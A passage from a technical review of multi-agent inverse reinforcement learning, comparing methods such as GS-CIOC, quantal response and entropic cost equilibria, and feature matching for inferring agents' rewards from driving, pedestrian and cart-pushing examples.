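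An observer who treats agent 2 as an obstacle can't explain agent 1's walk. With agent 2's path fixed at 0.6 and 0.8, nothing agent 1 does changes how close agent 2 gets to the goal. The goal term has no slope or curvature in agent 1's actions, so its weight drops out of the likelihood, as the toll did. To this observer, the walk looks like a mistake that lost agent 1 0.1 units with no benefit.

Assuming a single controller leads to a different error. With one shared reward, the observer would take agent 2's progress towards 1 as evidence that agent 2 is also rewarded for being there, and would expect agent 2 to head for the goal even if agent 1 walked the other way.

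Multiplying both rewards by 100 multiplies both sides of the linear system by 100, so the mean actions don't change. The actions only become less noisy, with agent 1's standard deviation in the first step falling from 1.2 to 0.12. Neumeyer and colleagues make the general point that, for linear dynamics and quadratic rewards, the mean actions are those of the ordinary Nash equilibrium, however noisy the agents are.

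### Fitting both rewards together

To infer the weights, the program runs the backward recursion along the recorded trajectory and adds up the log-probabilities of both agents' actions:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \big[\log \pi_1(u_{1,t} \mid x_{t-1}; \theta) + \log \pi_2(u_{2,t} \mid x_{t-1}; \theta)\big].$$

Every operation in the recursion is differentiable, so automatic differentiation can compute the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to the weights in $\theta$. After each gradient step updates the weights, the recursion runs again. The program does not need to train agents or search for an equilibrium far from the data.

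The two sets of weights must be fitted together because each agent's actions contain evidence about the other's reward. In the example, agent 1 would have no reason to move if agent 2 didn't care about staying close. The fit can become unstable if any $\Lambda_{11}$ or $\Lambda_{22}$ temporarily stops being positive definite. As a remedy, Neumeyer and colleagues suggest adding a dummy feature whose weight falls to zero, as Levine and Koltun did for one agent.

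### How coordination changes the spread of actions

Even when two agents do share a reward, it matters whether they can coordinate. Suppose each takes a single action, and both receive

$$r = -a(u_1^2 + u_2^2) - b(u_1 + u_2)^2, \qquad a = 1,\; b = 3.$$

The second term is similar to two people carrying a table, where if one pushes, the other should give way by the same amount. The best actions are zero, but noisy agents' actions scatter around zero.

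A single controller draws both actions together from a density proportional to $e^r$. This is a Gaussian with inverse covariance

$$2\begin{bmatrix}a+b & b\\ b & a+b\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}8 & 6\\ 6 & 8\end{bmatrix}.$$

When one agent controls both hands, each action has variance $8/28 \approx 0.286$, and the correlation between them is $-0.75$. Large deviations reduce the reward only slightly because the other hand compensates for them. Two independent agents can't coordinate in this way. Each averages over what the other might do, which gives $Q_1 = -4u_1^2$ plus a constant for the first agent. Each action then has variance $1/8 = 0.125$, and the correlation is zero.

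The average actions are the same in both cases, so an observer has to look at the scatter to tell them apart. The wrong assumption about coordination gives the wrong reward:

- If the agents coordinate but the observer assumes independence, the large variance looks like carelessness. The observer infers $a + b = 1.75$ instead of 4, so with the ratio of the weights held at its true value, both shrink to 44% of their true size.
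- If the agents are independent but the observer assumes a single controller, the missing correlation looks like indifference. The best fit is $a = 4$ and $b = 0$, which means that neither agent cares what the other does.

The obstacle shortcut also fails with independent agents. It assumes that agent 1 knew agent 2's recorded action $u_2$ and would respond with $-0.75u_2$. Agent 1 couldn't see $u_2$, so the missing response counts as an error in the fit. This is the same mistake as assuming that a driver foresaw a gust of wind. If the observer fixes the ratio of the weights at its true value, both estimated weights shrink to 64% of their true size. With both weights free, the obstacle fit also returns $a = 4$ and $b = 0$.

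A single step determines only the sum $a + b$, even under the correct model of independent agents. Longer interactions determine $a$ and $b$ separately, because the two weights affect the average movements differently.

### Recovering known weights

*Diversity in Action* tests the method on a longer version of this problem. Two simulated agents on a plane start at $(20, 20)$ and $(20, -20)$ and walk to the origin in 14 steps, with the shared reward

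$$r = -\sum_{k=1}^{2}\big(\alpha_1\|x_k\|^2 + \alpha_2\|u_k\|^2\big) - \alpha_3\|u_1 + u_2\|^2.$$

Both agents have to move in the same direction along the horizontal axis, and the last term penalises this. They move in opposite directions along the vertical axis, which the term does not penalise.

Muench and colleagues simulated 2,000 walks with independent agents and 2,000 with a single controller. The average actions were nearly identical. The correlation between the agents' deviations was $-0.1$ for the independent agents and $-0.7$ for the single controller. The single controller's actions also had 1.9 times the variance of the independent agents' actions. The one-step model predicts a similar ratio of $1/(1-\rho^2)$ for a correlation of $\rho$, which is 1.96 at $\rho = -0.7$.

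They then fitted the weights with GS-CIOC, starting from 1 for all three:

| Walks simulated with | Goal, $\alpha_1$ | Effort, $\alpha_2$ | Interaction, $\alpha_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Independent agents | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Single controller | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

GS-CIOC recovered the weights of the independent agents. For the single controller, it returned about half of each weight, as expected given that the variance nearly doubled. Halving every weight doesn't change the best plan, so this error mainly affects predictions of how much the agents will vary.

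In a harder test, the two agents had different weights, which rules out the single-controller model altogether. GS-CIOC again recovered all six weights. Muench and colleagues also applied ordinary CIOC to each agent in turn, with the other as an obstacle, and repeated this three times with new random seeds:

| | Agent 1, true | Agent 1, CIOC | Agent 2, true | Agent 2, CIOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
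| Goal | 0.40 | 0.245–0.248 | 0.20 | 0.122–0.123 |
| Effort | 1.50 | 1.017–1.043 | 1.00 | 0.712–0.723 |
| Interaction | 2.50 | 1.945–1.954 | 3.00 | 2.042–2.060 |

The narrow ranges show that the error is a bias, which more data wouldn't remove. The weights shrank by factors between 0.61 and 0.78, close to the 0.64 of the one-step example. Because the factors differ, the best plan changes too. For agent 1, the estimated weights overstate the interaction's importance relative to the goal by about a quarter.

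These tests favour GS-CIOC, because the same algorithm generated the data for the independent agents. They show that the method is implemented correctly and that 2,000 walks contain enough information to separate the weights, but not that the model describes anyone's behaviour.

### When other agents can pass for obstacles

Neumeyer and colleagues made the test more independent by generating the data with a different algorithm. It divides the states and actions into a grid and solves the soft Bellman recursion for one agent at a time, holding the other's policy fixed, and repeats this until neither policy changes. Unlike the fitting method, it makes no quadratic approximation, so errors from that approximation can show up in the fitted weights.

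In the crossing scenario, two agents approach an intersection on different roads, and each receives a bell-shaped penalty for being close to the other there. The observer knows every weight except the one on this penalty. CIOC's results were surprisingly close to GS-CIOC's, and both methods predicted the agents' behaviour much better than a model with no interaction. Neither recovered the exact weight, partly because the penalty isn't quadratic and partly because the grid rounds off states and actions.

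The attraction scenario resembles the leader and follower above. Agent 2 is rewarded for being near agent 1, and agent 1 is rewarded when agent 2 is at a particular place. CIOC had no gradient for the weight on agent 1's goal, so that weight stayed at its starting value. When all the rewards were quadratic, GS-CIOC's estimates were very close to the true values. When the attraction reward was bell-shaped, the estimates were biased but still useful for prediction.

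In the repulsion scenario, one agent approaches the other to drive it towards a goal. The first agent did this under the reward weights recovered by GS-CIOC but stood still under those recovered by CIOC.

The obstacle shortcut is therefore reasonable when agents mainly avoid each other, but it fails when one agent acts to change what another does. Neumeyer and colleagues recommend trying a single-agent method first to see whether its results make sense. This is sensible for prediction but riskier when the weights themselves matter, because CIOC also distorted the weights in the earlier test, where the agents weren't manipulating each other.

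GS-CIOC requires modest extra computation for two agents. One pass of the recursion over 500 short data points took about 160 milliseconds on a single processor core, or 40 on a graphics card. Computation grows quickly with the number of agents because the recursion must account for how each reacts to all the others, so Neumeyer and colleagues suggest including only an agent's nearest neighbours.

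### Predicting a zebra crossing

Given a reward, an observer can also use GS-CIOC to predict behaviour. If the reward isn't quadratic, one pass isn't enough, because the expansion is accurate only near the trajectory it starts from. The iterative version starts with a guessed trajectory, computes both policies, moves the trajectory part of the way towards their mean actions, and expands again around the result.

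*Diversity in Action* applies this to a car and a pedestrian at a zebra crossing over 12 time steps. Both have quadratic rewards for keeping to their lane, speed and reaching their goal. The car also has a non-quadratic reward that makes it wait while the pedestrian crosses. In one simulation, the pedestrian cares only about their own progress. In the other, the pedestrian also receives the car's reward for reaching its goal, and hurries at the start to let the car through sooner. A single-controller model couldn't represent this partial consideration, because the pedestrian would have to share all of the car's rewards.

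The computation took 0.5 seconds on a graphics card for one starting guess and 0.6 seconds for 100 guesses in parallel. Trying many guesses is useful because the iterations may settle on a local optimum and are not guaranteed to converge. Muench and colleagues found that the average paths predicted by GS-CIOC were close to those of the grid-based method, although they slightly overshot or undershot depending on the starting guess. GS-CIOC predicted the spread of the pedestrian's movements well when the pedestrian had only quadratic rewards, but it did not predict the spread of the car's movements well.

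Errors in the spread also bias the inferred weights, because the method estimates their size from how much the agents' behavior varies. As with CIOC, the method can also miss a much better response that an agent has elsewhere.

### From simulations to real pedestrians

All the GS-CIOC experiments used simulated agents. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* (Chandra, Karnan and colleagues, 2024) tested a related method on people crossing a busy university intersection. Like GS-CIOC, this method expands each person's cost to second order and computes Gaussian policies with a backward recursion. But it fits the weights one pedestrian at a time, by simulating trajectories and matching their average features to those of the recorded trajectories.

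On the intersection data, the predicted positions were off by 0.26 metres on average and 0.60 metres at the end of the walk. A single-agent maximum-entropy method had errors of 0.40 and 0.80 metres. The average error on these data therefore fell by about a third, although the abstract describes a more than twofold improvement. Averaged over this dataset and five older ones, the error more than halved, from 0.50 to 0.23 metres.

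The improvement may not come entirely from a better model of interaction. The single-agent method gives every pedestrian the same cost, so part of the improvement may come from allowing costs to differ between people. The data are also limited, because Chandra and colleagues built their 500 three-person examples by combining only 20 recorded walks, five in each direction. Some of the people in an example may never have encountered each other, and the same walks probably occur in both the training and the test examples.

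The quadratic approximation also sometimes produced invalid covariance matrices, because people tend to walk in straight lines at a steady speed, which gives the approximate cost almost no curvature. Chandra and colleagues repair these matrices by adding a correction to the diagonal. Levine and Koltun's dummy feature serves a similar purpose but, unlike this correction, disappears by the end of the fit. Chandra and colleagues chose the correction's form by trial and judgement, and they leave open how much it changes the pedestrians' predicted behaviour.

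## Noisy equilibrium among several agents

In GS-CIOC, each agent acts noisily and allows for the noise in the other agent's actions. *Diversity in Action* describes this model as very close to the quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics. *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games* (Mehr, Wang and Schwager, 2021) starts from the same concept but fits the costs differently. It solves the game again for each new guess at the weights, then compares the average behaviour in the solution with the demonstrations.

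### Quantal response equilibrium

At a Nash equilibrium, every agent makes a best response to the others. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) relaxed this in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. In their equilibrium, each agent chooses better actions more often than worse ones, given that the others do the same. In the usual logit form,

$$\pi^i(u^i) \propto e^{-\bar{c}^i(u^i)},$$

where $\bar{c}^i(u^i)$ is the average cost of action $u^i$ to agent $i$ when the others act with their own equilibrium probabilities.

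Suppose two drivers each choose between a short road and a long one. The long road costs 1. The short road costs 0 to a driver who has it alone, but 3 if both take it. If each driver expected the other to choose at random, the short road would cost 1.5 on average, and each would take it 38% of the time. But against a driver who takes it 38% of the time, the short road costs only 1.13, and the other driver would respond by taking it 47% of the time. The drivers are in equilibrium at 43%, because the response to 43% is also 43%. *EvoQRE* (2026), which applies noisy equilibrium to traffic simulation, distinguishes it from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which computes one agent's noisy response without requiring the agents' responses to fit each other.

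McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such an equilibrium exists and that the logit version approaches a Nash equilibrium as the noise shrinks. If all the costs in the example are ten times as large, the drivers take the short road 35% of the time, close to the Nash figure of one third.

Noise can also move average behaviour a long way from the Nash equilibrium. In *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) describe an experiment in which two sellers each chose a price between 60 and 160. The seller with the lower price sold one unit, while the other had to match that price and sold only a fraction of a unit. Each seller gains by slightly undercutting the other, so the only Nash equilibrium is a price of 60. When the fraction was 0.8, people charged 121 on average. The quantal response model predicted 128, using a noise level estimated from a different game. If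 one seller sometimes sets a high price by mistake, the other loses less by setting a high price too, which in turn makes high prices more likely from the first. An observer who assumed exact Nash play would have to attribute these prices to a preference, such as a wish to cooperate.

Researchers disagree about how much the concept rules out. Goeree and colleagues quote a 2008 objection by Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok that it can fit any behaviour in any one-shot game. They reply that this is true only if the errors may follow a different distribution for each action, and that the standard assumption of independent, identically distributed errors gives sharp predictions. The reply is convincing for laboratory games, where the experimenter sets the payoffs, but less so for an observer trying to infer the payoffs, because changing them can also make the model fit.

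### Games with several steps

In a game with several steps, an agent's choice depends on how it expects everyone, including itself, to behave later. McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, treat each decision as if a separate noisy agent made it. To find this *agent quantal response equilibrium*, one works backward from the end of the game, valuing each choice at the average payoff that follows when all later choices are noisy.

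McKelvey and Palfrey applied their model of noisy equilibrium to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or pass. In the four-move version, the first player can end the game immediately, taking 40 cents and leaving the other player 10. Each pass doubles both amounts and swaps which player would get the larger one. In every Nash equilibrium the first player ends the game at the first move, but only 7% did so in the experiment. The share of players who took the money rose to 38%, 64% and 75% at the later moves. When McKelvey and Palfrey first reported the experiment in 1992, they attributed the passing to altruism. They later found that noise could account for it, because passing is worthwhile if the other player may well pass too.

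Mehr and colleagues extend the idea to continuous states and actions. With $u_t$ now the action taken in state $x_t$, they define the cost-to-go of agent $i$ as

$$Q^i_t(x_t, \mathbf{u}_t) = c^i(x_t,\mathbf{u}_t) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=t+1}^{T} c^i(x_k,\mathbf{u}_k)\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{u}_t$ contains the actions of all the agents. Averaging over the other agents' current actions gives $\bar{Q}^i_t(x_t,u^i_t)$. The policies form an *entropic cost equilibrium* if, for every agent and at every step,

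$$\pi^i_t(u^i_t \mid x_t) \propto e^{-\bar{Q}^i_t(x_t,u^i_t)}.$$

No agent sees another's current action, so in any given state the agents' actions are independent. Their policies still depend on each other through $\bar{Q}^i_t$.

### The theorem and its missing entropy

The main theorem of Mehr and colleagues states that a set of policies is an entropic cost equilibrium exactly when it is a feedback Nash equilibrium of a second game, in which each agent's cost at every step is

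$$\tilde{c}^i(x_t,\mathbf{u}_t) = c^i(x_t,\mathbf{u}_t) - \mathcal{H}\big(\pi^i_t(\cdot \mid x_t)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the agent's own policy. The agents in the second game are perfectly rational, but they get a bonus for being unpredictable.

At the last step this is correct. If $\bar{c}^i$ is the agent's cost averaged over the others' actions, then for any policy $\pi$,

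$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\bar{c}^i] - \mathcal{H}(\pi) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, e^{-\bar{c}^i}/Z\big) - \log Z, \qquad Z = \int e^{-\bar{c}^i(u)}\,du.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so the best policy is $e^{-\bar{c}^i}/Z$, as the definition requires. The same equivalence holds for every one-shot game, and *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (2022) uses it to define the logit equilibrium.

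In the game with the bonus, the value of the last step is $-\log Z$ (the paper omits the minus sign), which equals the average cost minus the entropy of the last policy. The problem first appears at the second-to-last step, where the proof adds this value to the current cost and calls the sum $\bar{Q}^i$. As defined, $\bar{Q}^i$ contains only average costs, so the two quantities differ by the expected entropy of the agent's later policies. If that entropy doesn't depend on the agent's current action, it cancels when the probabilities are normalised, and the theorem holds. Otherwise the definition and the theorem describe different behaviour.

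A single driver is enough to show this, since one agent is a special case of the game. The driver picks a lane and then makes one steering movement $u$, which costs $\tfrac12u^2$ in the wide lane and $2u^2$ in the narrow one. The lanes are otherwise equally good. The driver's steering has standard deviation 1 in the wide lane and 0.5 in the narrow one, so its average cost is 0.5 in both. By the definition, the driver therefore picks each lane half the time. In the game with the entropy bonus, the wide lane is worth $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ more because it leaves more room for varied steering, so the driver picks it two thirds of the time.

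The choice of version therefore affects the inferred costs. If drivers pick the wide lane two thirds of the time, an observer who uses the bonus concludes that they have no preference between the lanes, while one who uses the definition concludes that they dislike the narrow lane by 0.69 units.

The simplest repair is to subtract the later entropies in the definition of $Q^i_t$. The theorem then holds, and with one agent the model reduces to the soft Bellman recursion, as Mehr and colleagues intend. *MPOGames* (2022) does this by defining the equilibrium directly as a Nash equilibrium with an entropy bonus. GS-CIOC also includes the later entropies, through its soft maximum. Without the repair, the definition is a continuous version of the agent quantal response equilibrium. That is also a good model of behaviour, but a different one, and *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal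 Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) distinguishes the two. Nobody has shown which describes drivers better.

### The coupled recursion

The discrepancy vanishes when the dynamics are linear, the costs quadratic and the noise Gaussian. The policies are then Gaussian with a covariance that doesn't depend on the state, so neither does their entropy. Let

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + \sum_j B^ju^j_t + w_t, \qquad c^i = \tfrac12x_t^TQ^ix_t + (l^i)^Tx_t + \tfrac12\sum_j (u^j_t)^TR^{ij}u^j_t.$$

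The matrix $R^{ij}$ is the cost to agent $i$ of agent $j$'s effort. Suppose the remaining cost of agent $i$ from step $t+1$ is $\tfrac12x^TZ^i_{t+1}x + (\xi^i_{t+1})^Tx$ plus a constant. Its policy at step $t$ is

$$u^i_t \sim \mathcal{N}\big(-K^i_tx_t - \alpha^i_t,\; \Sigma^i_t\big), \qquad \Sigma^i_t = \big(R^{ii} + (B^i)^TZ^i_{t+1}B^i\big)^{-1}.$$

The gains $K^i_t$ and offsets $\alpha^i_t$ of all the agents solve two sets of linear equations:

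$$(\Sigma^i_t)^{-1}K^i_t + (B^i)^TZ^i_{t+1}\sum_{j\ne i}B^jK^j_t = (B^i)^TZ^i_{t+1}A,$$

$$(\Sigma^i_t)^{-1}\alpha^i_t + (B^i)^TZ^i_{t+1}\sum_{j\ne i}B^j\alpha^j_t = (B^i)^T\xi^i_{t+1}.$$

With $F_t = A - \sum_jB^jK^j_t$ and $\beta_t = -\sum_jB^j\alpha^j_t$, the average next state is $F_tx_t + \beta_t$, and the remaining cost moves back one step:

$$Z^i_t = Q^i + F_t^TZ^i_{t+1}F_t + \sum_j (K^j_t)^TR^{ij}K^j_t,$$

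$$\xi^i_t = l^i + F_t^T\big(\xi^i_{t+1} + Z^i_{t+1}\beta_t\big) + \sum_j (K^j_t)^TR^{ij}\alpha^j_t.$$

The recursion starts from $Z^i_T = Q^i$ and $\xi^i_T = l^i$. Mehr and colleagues leave $l^i$ out of the last equation. A programmer has to put it back, or the agents will ignore the linear part of the cost at every step except the final one.

For example, two people push a cart towards a mark at 0. The cart moves by $x' = x + u^1 + u^2$, and each person pays $\tfrac12x'^2$ plus $\tfrac12r_i(u^i)^2$ for their own effort. If both effort weights are 1, the equations for the last push are

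$$2K^1 + K^2 = 1, \qquad K^1 + 2K^2 = 1,$$

so each person corrects a third of the deviation, with variance 0.5. If the second person's effort weight is 3, the second equation becomes $K^1 + 4K^2 = 1$. The second person now corrects only a seventh, and the first corrects three sevenths, although the first person's own cost hasn't changed.

As in GS-CIOC, the means are those of the ordinary Nash equilibrium, and the noise affects only the covariances. Mehr and colleagues also allow each agent a temperature $\gamma^i$ that divides its costs, as the noise level $\tau$ did for a single driver. In the linear-quadratic case, the temperature multiplies the agent's covariance. They set every temperature to 1 in their fits. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) instead infers the noise level together with the rewards in two-player zero-sum games.

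### Nonlinear games

For nonlinear dynamics and general costs, the program solves a series of linear-quadratic games, much as the iterative version of GS-CIOC does. It starts from the path that results when all gains and offsets are zero, then repeats the expansion and the coupled recursion until the path stops changing. Finally, it draws noisy trajectories around the final path.

A full step can take the agents far from the region where the approximation is accurate. The program therefore applies the actions $\bar{u}^i_t - K^i_t\,\delta x_t - \epsilon\,\alpha^i_t$, where $\bar{u}^i_t$ is the previous action and $\delta x_t$ is the deviation from the previous path. It starts with $\epsilon = 1$ and halves $\epsilon$ until the new path stays close enough to the old one.

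The program finds the path without using the noise, because the means in each linear-quadratic game don't depend on it, and adds the noise only at the end. It therefore can't reproduce a shift like the one in the pricing experiment, where noise changed what the average player did. It also can't reproduce the preference for the wide lane. The theorem gives the agents a reason to prefer more room, but the solver's quadratic expansion omits that reason because a small change in lane width has no effect on the cost around a perfectly steady drive.

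### Matching features agent by agent

To infer the costs, Mehr and colleagues write each one as a weighted sum of known features, $c^i = (w^i)^T\phi^i$, and adjust the weights until the features have the same averages in simulated play as in the demonstrations. For one agent at a time, the program draws trajectories from the equilibrium under the current weights and makes the update

$$w^i \leftarrow w^i - \eta\big(\bar{\phi}^i_{\text{demo}} - \mathbb{E}_w[\phi^i]\big),$$

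where $\eta$ is the step size. As with one agent, the cost weight falls if the feature is more common in the demonstrations than in the simulations, and rises if it is less common. The program then solves the game again before it updates the next agent, because a change in one agent's costs changes everyone's behaviour.

The cart example shows why the program has to cycle through the agents repeatedly. Suppose both effort weights are really 1, the cart starts at 3, and the observer's current guesses are 1 for the first person and 3 for the second. In the model, the second person does too little, so the first pushes harder than in the demonstrations. The first person's average squared effort is 2.15 in the model and 1.5 in the demonstrations. The first update therefore raises the first person's weight, even though it was already correct. The second person's weight then falls, which removes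 the cause of the error, and both weights settle at 1 if the steps are small enough.

With one agent, the update follows the gradient of the likelihood. In a game, this is true only if the other agents' policies stay fixed, which they don't. The update also ignores the evidence about agent $i$'s costs in the other agents' actions, which they choose in anticipation of what agent $i$ will do. Mehr and colleagues compare the procedure to block coordinate descent, which improves one group of variables at a time, but they don't prove that it converges. In the journal version, Mehr, Wang and colleagues (2023) report that the weights in their simulations reached the same values from different starting points and regardless of the order in which the program updated the agents.

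*Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents an earlier method that also covers games with feedback play. According to Mehr and colleagues, the method neglects the coupling between agents when it computes trajectory probabilities, and it requires the agents' feedback policies in advance.

GS-CIOC scores the recorded actions directly instead of solving the game again, and it also uses the evidence in the other agents' actions. Avoiding the solver matters most when a game has several local equilibria. For example, two pedestrians might pass each other on the left, while the solver finds an equilibrium where they pass on the right, closer to a wall. The simulated pedestrians then walk closer to the wall than the recorded ones did, so feature matching raises the penalty for being near it, as if the real pedestrians had kept away on purpose. GS-CIOC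 expands around the recorded path on the left, so the equilibrium on the right doesn't affect the result. CIOC had the same advantage with the driver on the poor route.

Feature matching has the advantage that its weights must reproduce the demonstrators' average behaviour when simulated agents act on them throughout the task. A good score near the recorded trajectories doesn't guarantee this.

### Avoiding collisions

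Mehr and colleagues first tested the method on two or three simulated agents that had to reach their goals without colliding. Each agent's cost had three features: departure from a straight path to the goal, closeness to the other agents, and control effort. The weights on these features differed between agents. The training data were 200 trajectories drawn from the approximate equilibrium under the true costs.

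Mehr and colleagues compared their method with Levine and Koltun's CIOC, which they applied to one agent at a time, treating the others as moving obstacles. They placed the agents in new starting positions and solved the game under the true costs and under each set of learned costs. They then simulated 200 runs of each solution and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learned and true distributions of every feature. For the first agent's path in one two-agent task, the divergence was 0.054 with their method and 1.701 with CIOC. If the distributions were bell curves of equal width, their centres would be 0.3 and 1.8 standard deviations apart, respectively.

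The table averages the published divergences over the agents and over two test tasks for each number of agents.

| Feature | Two agents, new method | Two agents, CIOC | Three agents, new method | Three agents, CIOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path to goal | 0.06 | 1.15 | 0.06 | 1.46 |
| Closeness to others | 0.05 | 1.43 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| Control effort | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The new method did better than CIOC in 27 of the 30 individual comparisons. The three exceptions were the control-effort results for all three agents in one task, where CIOC's divergences were 0.054, 0.039 and 0.022, against 0.063, 0.144 and 0.066 for the new method. Averaged over both three-agent tasks, the methods were about equally good on effort. Modelling the game helped most on the features that involve where the agents went and how close they came to each other.

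CIOC's costs also made the agents finish too close to their goals. In the first two-agent task, the agents ended on average 0.21 and 0.32 units away under the true costs, 0.23 and 0.32 under the new method's costs, and 0.14 and 0.25 under CIOC's. CIOC may have given too little weight to keeping clear of others, but confirming this would require the learned weights. Mehr and colleagues knew the true weights and could have compared them with the learned ones, but they report only the resulting behaviour, which different weights can sometimes reproduce almost equally well.

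The test also favoured the new method in two ways. First, the demonstrations came from the same equilibrium model and solver that the method uses for fitting, so the results show that the fit works when its assumptions are true. Second, the CIOC program's running time grew with the cube of the trajectory length, so Mehr and colleagues cut the demonstrations into shorter pieces for it. An early swerve to avoid a later collision is hard to explain from a piece that ends before the agents meet. Levine and Koltun's linear-time recursion would have made the cuts unnecessary. The comparison didn't include GS-CIOC, the closest rival. The journal version adds a 2021 method by Peters and colleagues that infers costs in dynamic games from noisy observations, and the new method outperformed it too.

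### Merging onto a highway

The second test used 87 recorded merges from a single highway on-ramp in China. Each record has three cars: the merging car, the one ahead of it and the one behind. Mehr and colleagues treated the car ahead as an obstacle and assumed the other two were in an entropic cost equilibrium. They fitted nine features covering progress, comfort and safety.

Besides CIOC, they compared the method with the *intelligent driver model*, a formula that traffic engineers use to predict how a driver follows the car in front. They fitted its parameters to the same data. For each merge, they ran ten simulations and measured how far the simulated cars strayed from the real cars' positions over five seconds. The new method's error was about the same as the driver model's and clearly smaller than CIOC's. This is a good result for a general method, because experts designed the driver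 model for this kind of traffic.

The averages over whole merges are less clear:

| | Real drivers | New method | Driver model | CIOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of merging car (m/s) | 3.27 | 3.37 | 2.88 | 2.95 |
| Speed of car behind (m/s) | 2.89 | 2.59 | 2.57 | 2.41 |
| Distance to car ahead (m) | 7.77 | 7.44 | 7.95 | 8.04 |
| Distance to car behind (m) | 7.45 | 8.72 | 6.84 | 7.01 |

The new method predicted both speeds most accurately and both distances least accurately. Mehr and colleagues consider the three methods similar on distance and suggest that distances are inherently more uncertain. But of these outcomes, the distance between the merging car and the one behind depends most directly on how those two drivers deal with each other, and they are the only pair that the method models as a game. The new method overestimated that distance by 17%, while CIOC, which ignores the drivers'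 reactions, underestimated it by 6%. The merges therefore support using the method to predict speeds and positions, but they are weak evidence that it learned how much these drivers care about the gap between them.

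## Computing equilibria inside the fit

The method of Mehr and colleagues re-solves the whole game after every change to the weights. This is harder than re-solving one agent's planning problem, because a change in one agent's weights changes everyone's behaviour. The solver has to find a set of policies that are consistent with each other, and there may be more than one such set.

The search for the weights is also harder. *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations* (Li, Chiu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two players push a number $x$ towards zero over two moves, with $x' = x + u^1 + u^2$. The observer knows their effort weights, 1 and 2, sees only $x$, and wants to find the weights they place on $x^2$. The pairs (1, 1) and (0.5, 2) produce the same path because the players swap their shares of the work. In the last move, player 1 corrects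 40% of the deviation and player 2 corrects 20% under the first pair. These shares are reversed under the second pair. Halfway between the pairs, at (0.75, 1.5), the path is slightly different. The objective is therefore not convex, and a program that improves the weights gradually may stop at either solution.

*Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (2025) gives a numerical proof of the same difficulty for agents who may misjudge each other's costs. The loss is 0.061 at one set of parameters, 0.603 at another and 0.404 halfway between them. A convex loss could be at most 0.332 at that midpoint, so this loss is not convex.

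### Local and true equilibria

Most solvers for continuous games only look for a *local equilibrium*, where no agent gains by a small deviation. Suppose two cars drive one behind the other on a road with lane centres at $-1$ and $1$. Driver $i$ chooses a position $u_i$ across the road and pays

$$J_i = (u_i^2 - 1)^2 + c\,u_1u_2, \qquad c = 0.2.$$

The first term penalizes distance from the centre of a lane, and the second penalizes sharing a lane. If both cars are at 0.975, each driver's total penalty is 0.19, and any small change in a driver's own position increases it. But a driver who moved to the other lane would reduce it to $-0.20$, so the shared lane is a local equilibrium but not a true one. The two true equilibria have the cars in different lanes, at 1.025 and $-1.025$, and differ only in which driver takes which lane.

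Now suppose that the drivers share a lane, perhaps because neither has thought of changing, and an observer wants to infer $c$. At a local equilibrium, driver 1's slope is zero:

$$4u_1(u_1^2 - 1) + c\,u_2 = 0.$$

Substituting the recorded positions gives the correct value, 0.2. An observer who assumes a true equilibrium can't explain the shared lane with any positive $c$. The closest fit is $c = 0$, which implies that the drivers don't mind sharing. This is the same error as explaining a driver's poor route by a dislike of motorways.

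The opposite mismatch occurs when the drivers play a true equilibrium but the observer's solver settles on the shared lane. The simulated cars are both on the right, while one of the real cars is on the left. Raising $c$ moves the shared position towards the middle of the road and reduces the total squared error, so the fit overestimates $c$. If the solver finds separate lanes but swaps the cars, the fit underestimates $c$. GS-CIOC avoids both errors, as it does with the two pedestrians passing each other.

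Checking only the slopes admits some outcomes that aren't even local equilibria. If both cars straddle the line at 0, both slopes are zero for every value of $c$, but each driver would gain by moving in either direction.

An observer can also test for a true equilibrium without computing one. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) does this with a min-max problem, searching for the deviations from the recorded behaviour that would benefit the agents most while adjusting the costs to make that benefit as small as possible. The problem is tractable if each agent's payoff is concave in its own actions and depends on the unknown parameters in a suitable way. The set of costs that explain the behaviour can then be convex even when the set of equilibria is not. However, with concave payoffs every local equilibrium is a true one, so the result does not cover behaviour that is only locally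 optimal. The two-lane road violates the concavity condition, as do most driving problems in which a car can pass on either side.

### Checking each agent's slopes

The methods that need the least computation extend inverse KKT to several agents. They choose the weights that minimize the violation of every agent's first-order conditions at the recorded states and actions, so they never solve the game. If the cost functions are weighted sums of features, the problem is convex and splits into a separate problem for each agent.

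*Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations* (Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2023) objects that this separation neglects the interaction between players. But the separation is correct for exact records of open-loop play. In an open-loop equilibrium, each agent's action sequence is best given the other agents' fixed sequences, so its optimality condition doesn't depend on the others' costs.

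For example, suppose two people have two chances to push a cart towards a mark at 0, starting from 13. Each minimizes the sum of $\tfrac12x^2$, where $x$ is the cart's final position, and $\tfrac12ru^2$ for each of their own pushes $u$, with $r = 1$. In open-loop play, one more unit of push brings the cart one unit closer to the mark, so each push satisfies $ru = x$. Both people push 2.6 each time, and the cart stops at 2.6. An observer who looks only at the first person gets $r = 2.6/2.6 = 1$, the correct value.

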